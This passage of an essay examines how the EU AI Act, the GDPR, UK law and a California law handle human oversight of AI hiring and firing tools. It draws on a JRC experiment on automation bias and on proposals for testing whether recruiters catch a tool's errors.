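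The Act partly addresses Green's concerns. It requires checks on data, accuracy and security in addition to human oversight, and under the draft guidelines a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. But Green's second step could still apply to a tool that meets these requirements on paper and remains unfair. The Act also partly addresses Elish's concern by putting the duties on the provider and the employer instead of the individual recruiter. However, Articles 14 and 26 do not prevent a manager from telling a rejected applicant or a court that the recruiter had the final say.

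### What professionals did with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes its experiment with 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops.

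The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the discriminatory generic one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own biases still had an effect.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both results can occur together. Suppose people follow the AI in a share *f* of cases, whether or not it is biased, and otherwise decide for themselves:

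final bias = *f* × AI's bias + (1 − *f*) × person's bias

If an AI favours men by 20 percentage points, people deciding alone favour them by 5, and people follow the AI 70% of the time, the final gap is 15.5 points (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5). Replacing the AI with a fair one reduces the gap to 1.5 points. In this example, adding a person reduces the gap slightly, even though the person does not detect the AI's bias, but replacing the AI reduces it far more.

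The experiment is good evidence for Green's first step. It also answers an objection to the 528-person hiring experiment, because its participants were professionals from the relevant fields. It does not test whether oversight makes people accept a bad system, as Green's second step claims, or who is blamed when something goes wrong.

In the interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests a cause that training on automation bias would not remove. Under Article 26, an employer could provide the guidance as part of the required training and support. The experiment can't show how well participants would do with it.

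### Better institutions and tested overseers

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This process would have helped the opponents of Smart Check on Amsterdam's Participation Council. Public approval suits a welfare office better than a private employer, but an employer could still be required to produce the evidence.

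Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that making people aware of it will be enough. A provider might put a warning in the manual and consider the duty fulfilled. They argue that because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, the provider should have to show that its measures work.

Laux and Ruschemeier also find a mismatch between who has the duty to address automation bias and who can act on it. The Act explicitly mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls workload, training and much of what makes a tired recruiter accept a score without thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 as requiring employers to address automation bias too. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

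A violation would be difficult to prove, because one wrong decision does not show that a recruiter relied too much on the tool. She might have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts examine the records, including how quickly she approved each result. If she accepted twenty shortlists in two minutes, for example, she can hardly have read them.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which ten men and ten women apply, and the employer interviews four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness limit of 80%, but interviewing one more woman would close the gap. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even then, the provider's limit would not settle whether the employer had broken EU discrimination law, which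 has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

Improving a system's accuracy can also make people worse at overseeing it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research suggesting that people trust an accurate system more and so miss more of its failures. Article 14 names automation bias, so the post goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge such problems. However, the article does not specify a remedy.

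#### How to test an overseer

One way to test human oversight is to measure how many mistakes the overseer catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing between a checklist, which takes few resources but may miss the problem, and an experiment, which takes many and must fit each workplace.

An employer could add fictitious applications to the recruiter's work, including strong candidates with wrongly low scores, and count how many of those candidates she rescues. A small test would give only a rough estimate. If she rescued ten of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The employer would also have to repeat the test after a major update to the tool or a large increase in her workload. Still, even a small test would identify a recruiter who rescued none, which the employer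 could not learn from an organisational chart.

It is not enough for a human overseer to catch more mistakes if she also rejects good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could protect themselves by encouraging overseers to distrust the system, which would leave employers and applicants to deal with the extra mistakes. A fair test would therefore include correct scores as well as incorrect ones and measure how often she overrules each.

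They do not expect lawmakers to require such tests for every high-risk system. They propose, more modestly, that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have approved. This could rule out methods known to fail, but a company could still complete the checklist without learning how its own recruiters behave.

### How other laws treat the human decision

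Green found that policies tend to restrict decisions made solely by machines, stress the human's right to overrule the machine, or require meaningful human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act mainly stresses the right to overrule. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead restricts solely automated decisions, banning them, with some exceptions, if they have legal or similarly serious effects.

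A 2023 Court of Justice judgment made it harder to get around that ban by adding a human who approves everything. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the judgment, a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on the score, even when the person responsible could decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The recruitment tool might be an example. If the recruiter never opens the 395 low-scoring applications, the tool has in effect rejected those applicants, however carefully she reads the other five.

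The UK has moved to the third approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it, so the test depends directly on what the person contributed. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But the UK also permits automated decisions more widely than the EU does, if people can challenge them and ask for a human to intervene. The strictest limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

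California adopted a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. Any such rule depends on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. But a human check should be easier for firing than for hiring, since a manager can review one employee's work and hear their side, while the recruiter has 400 applicants she has never met.
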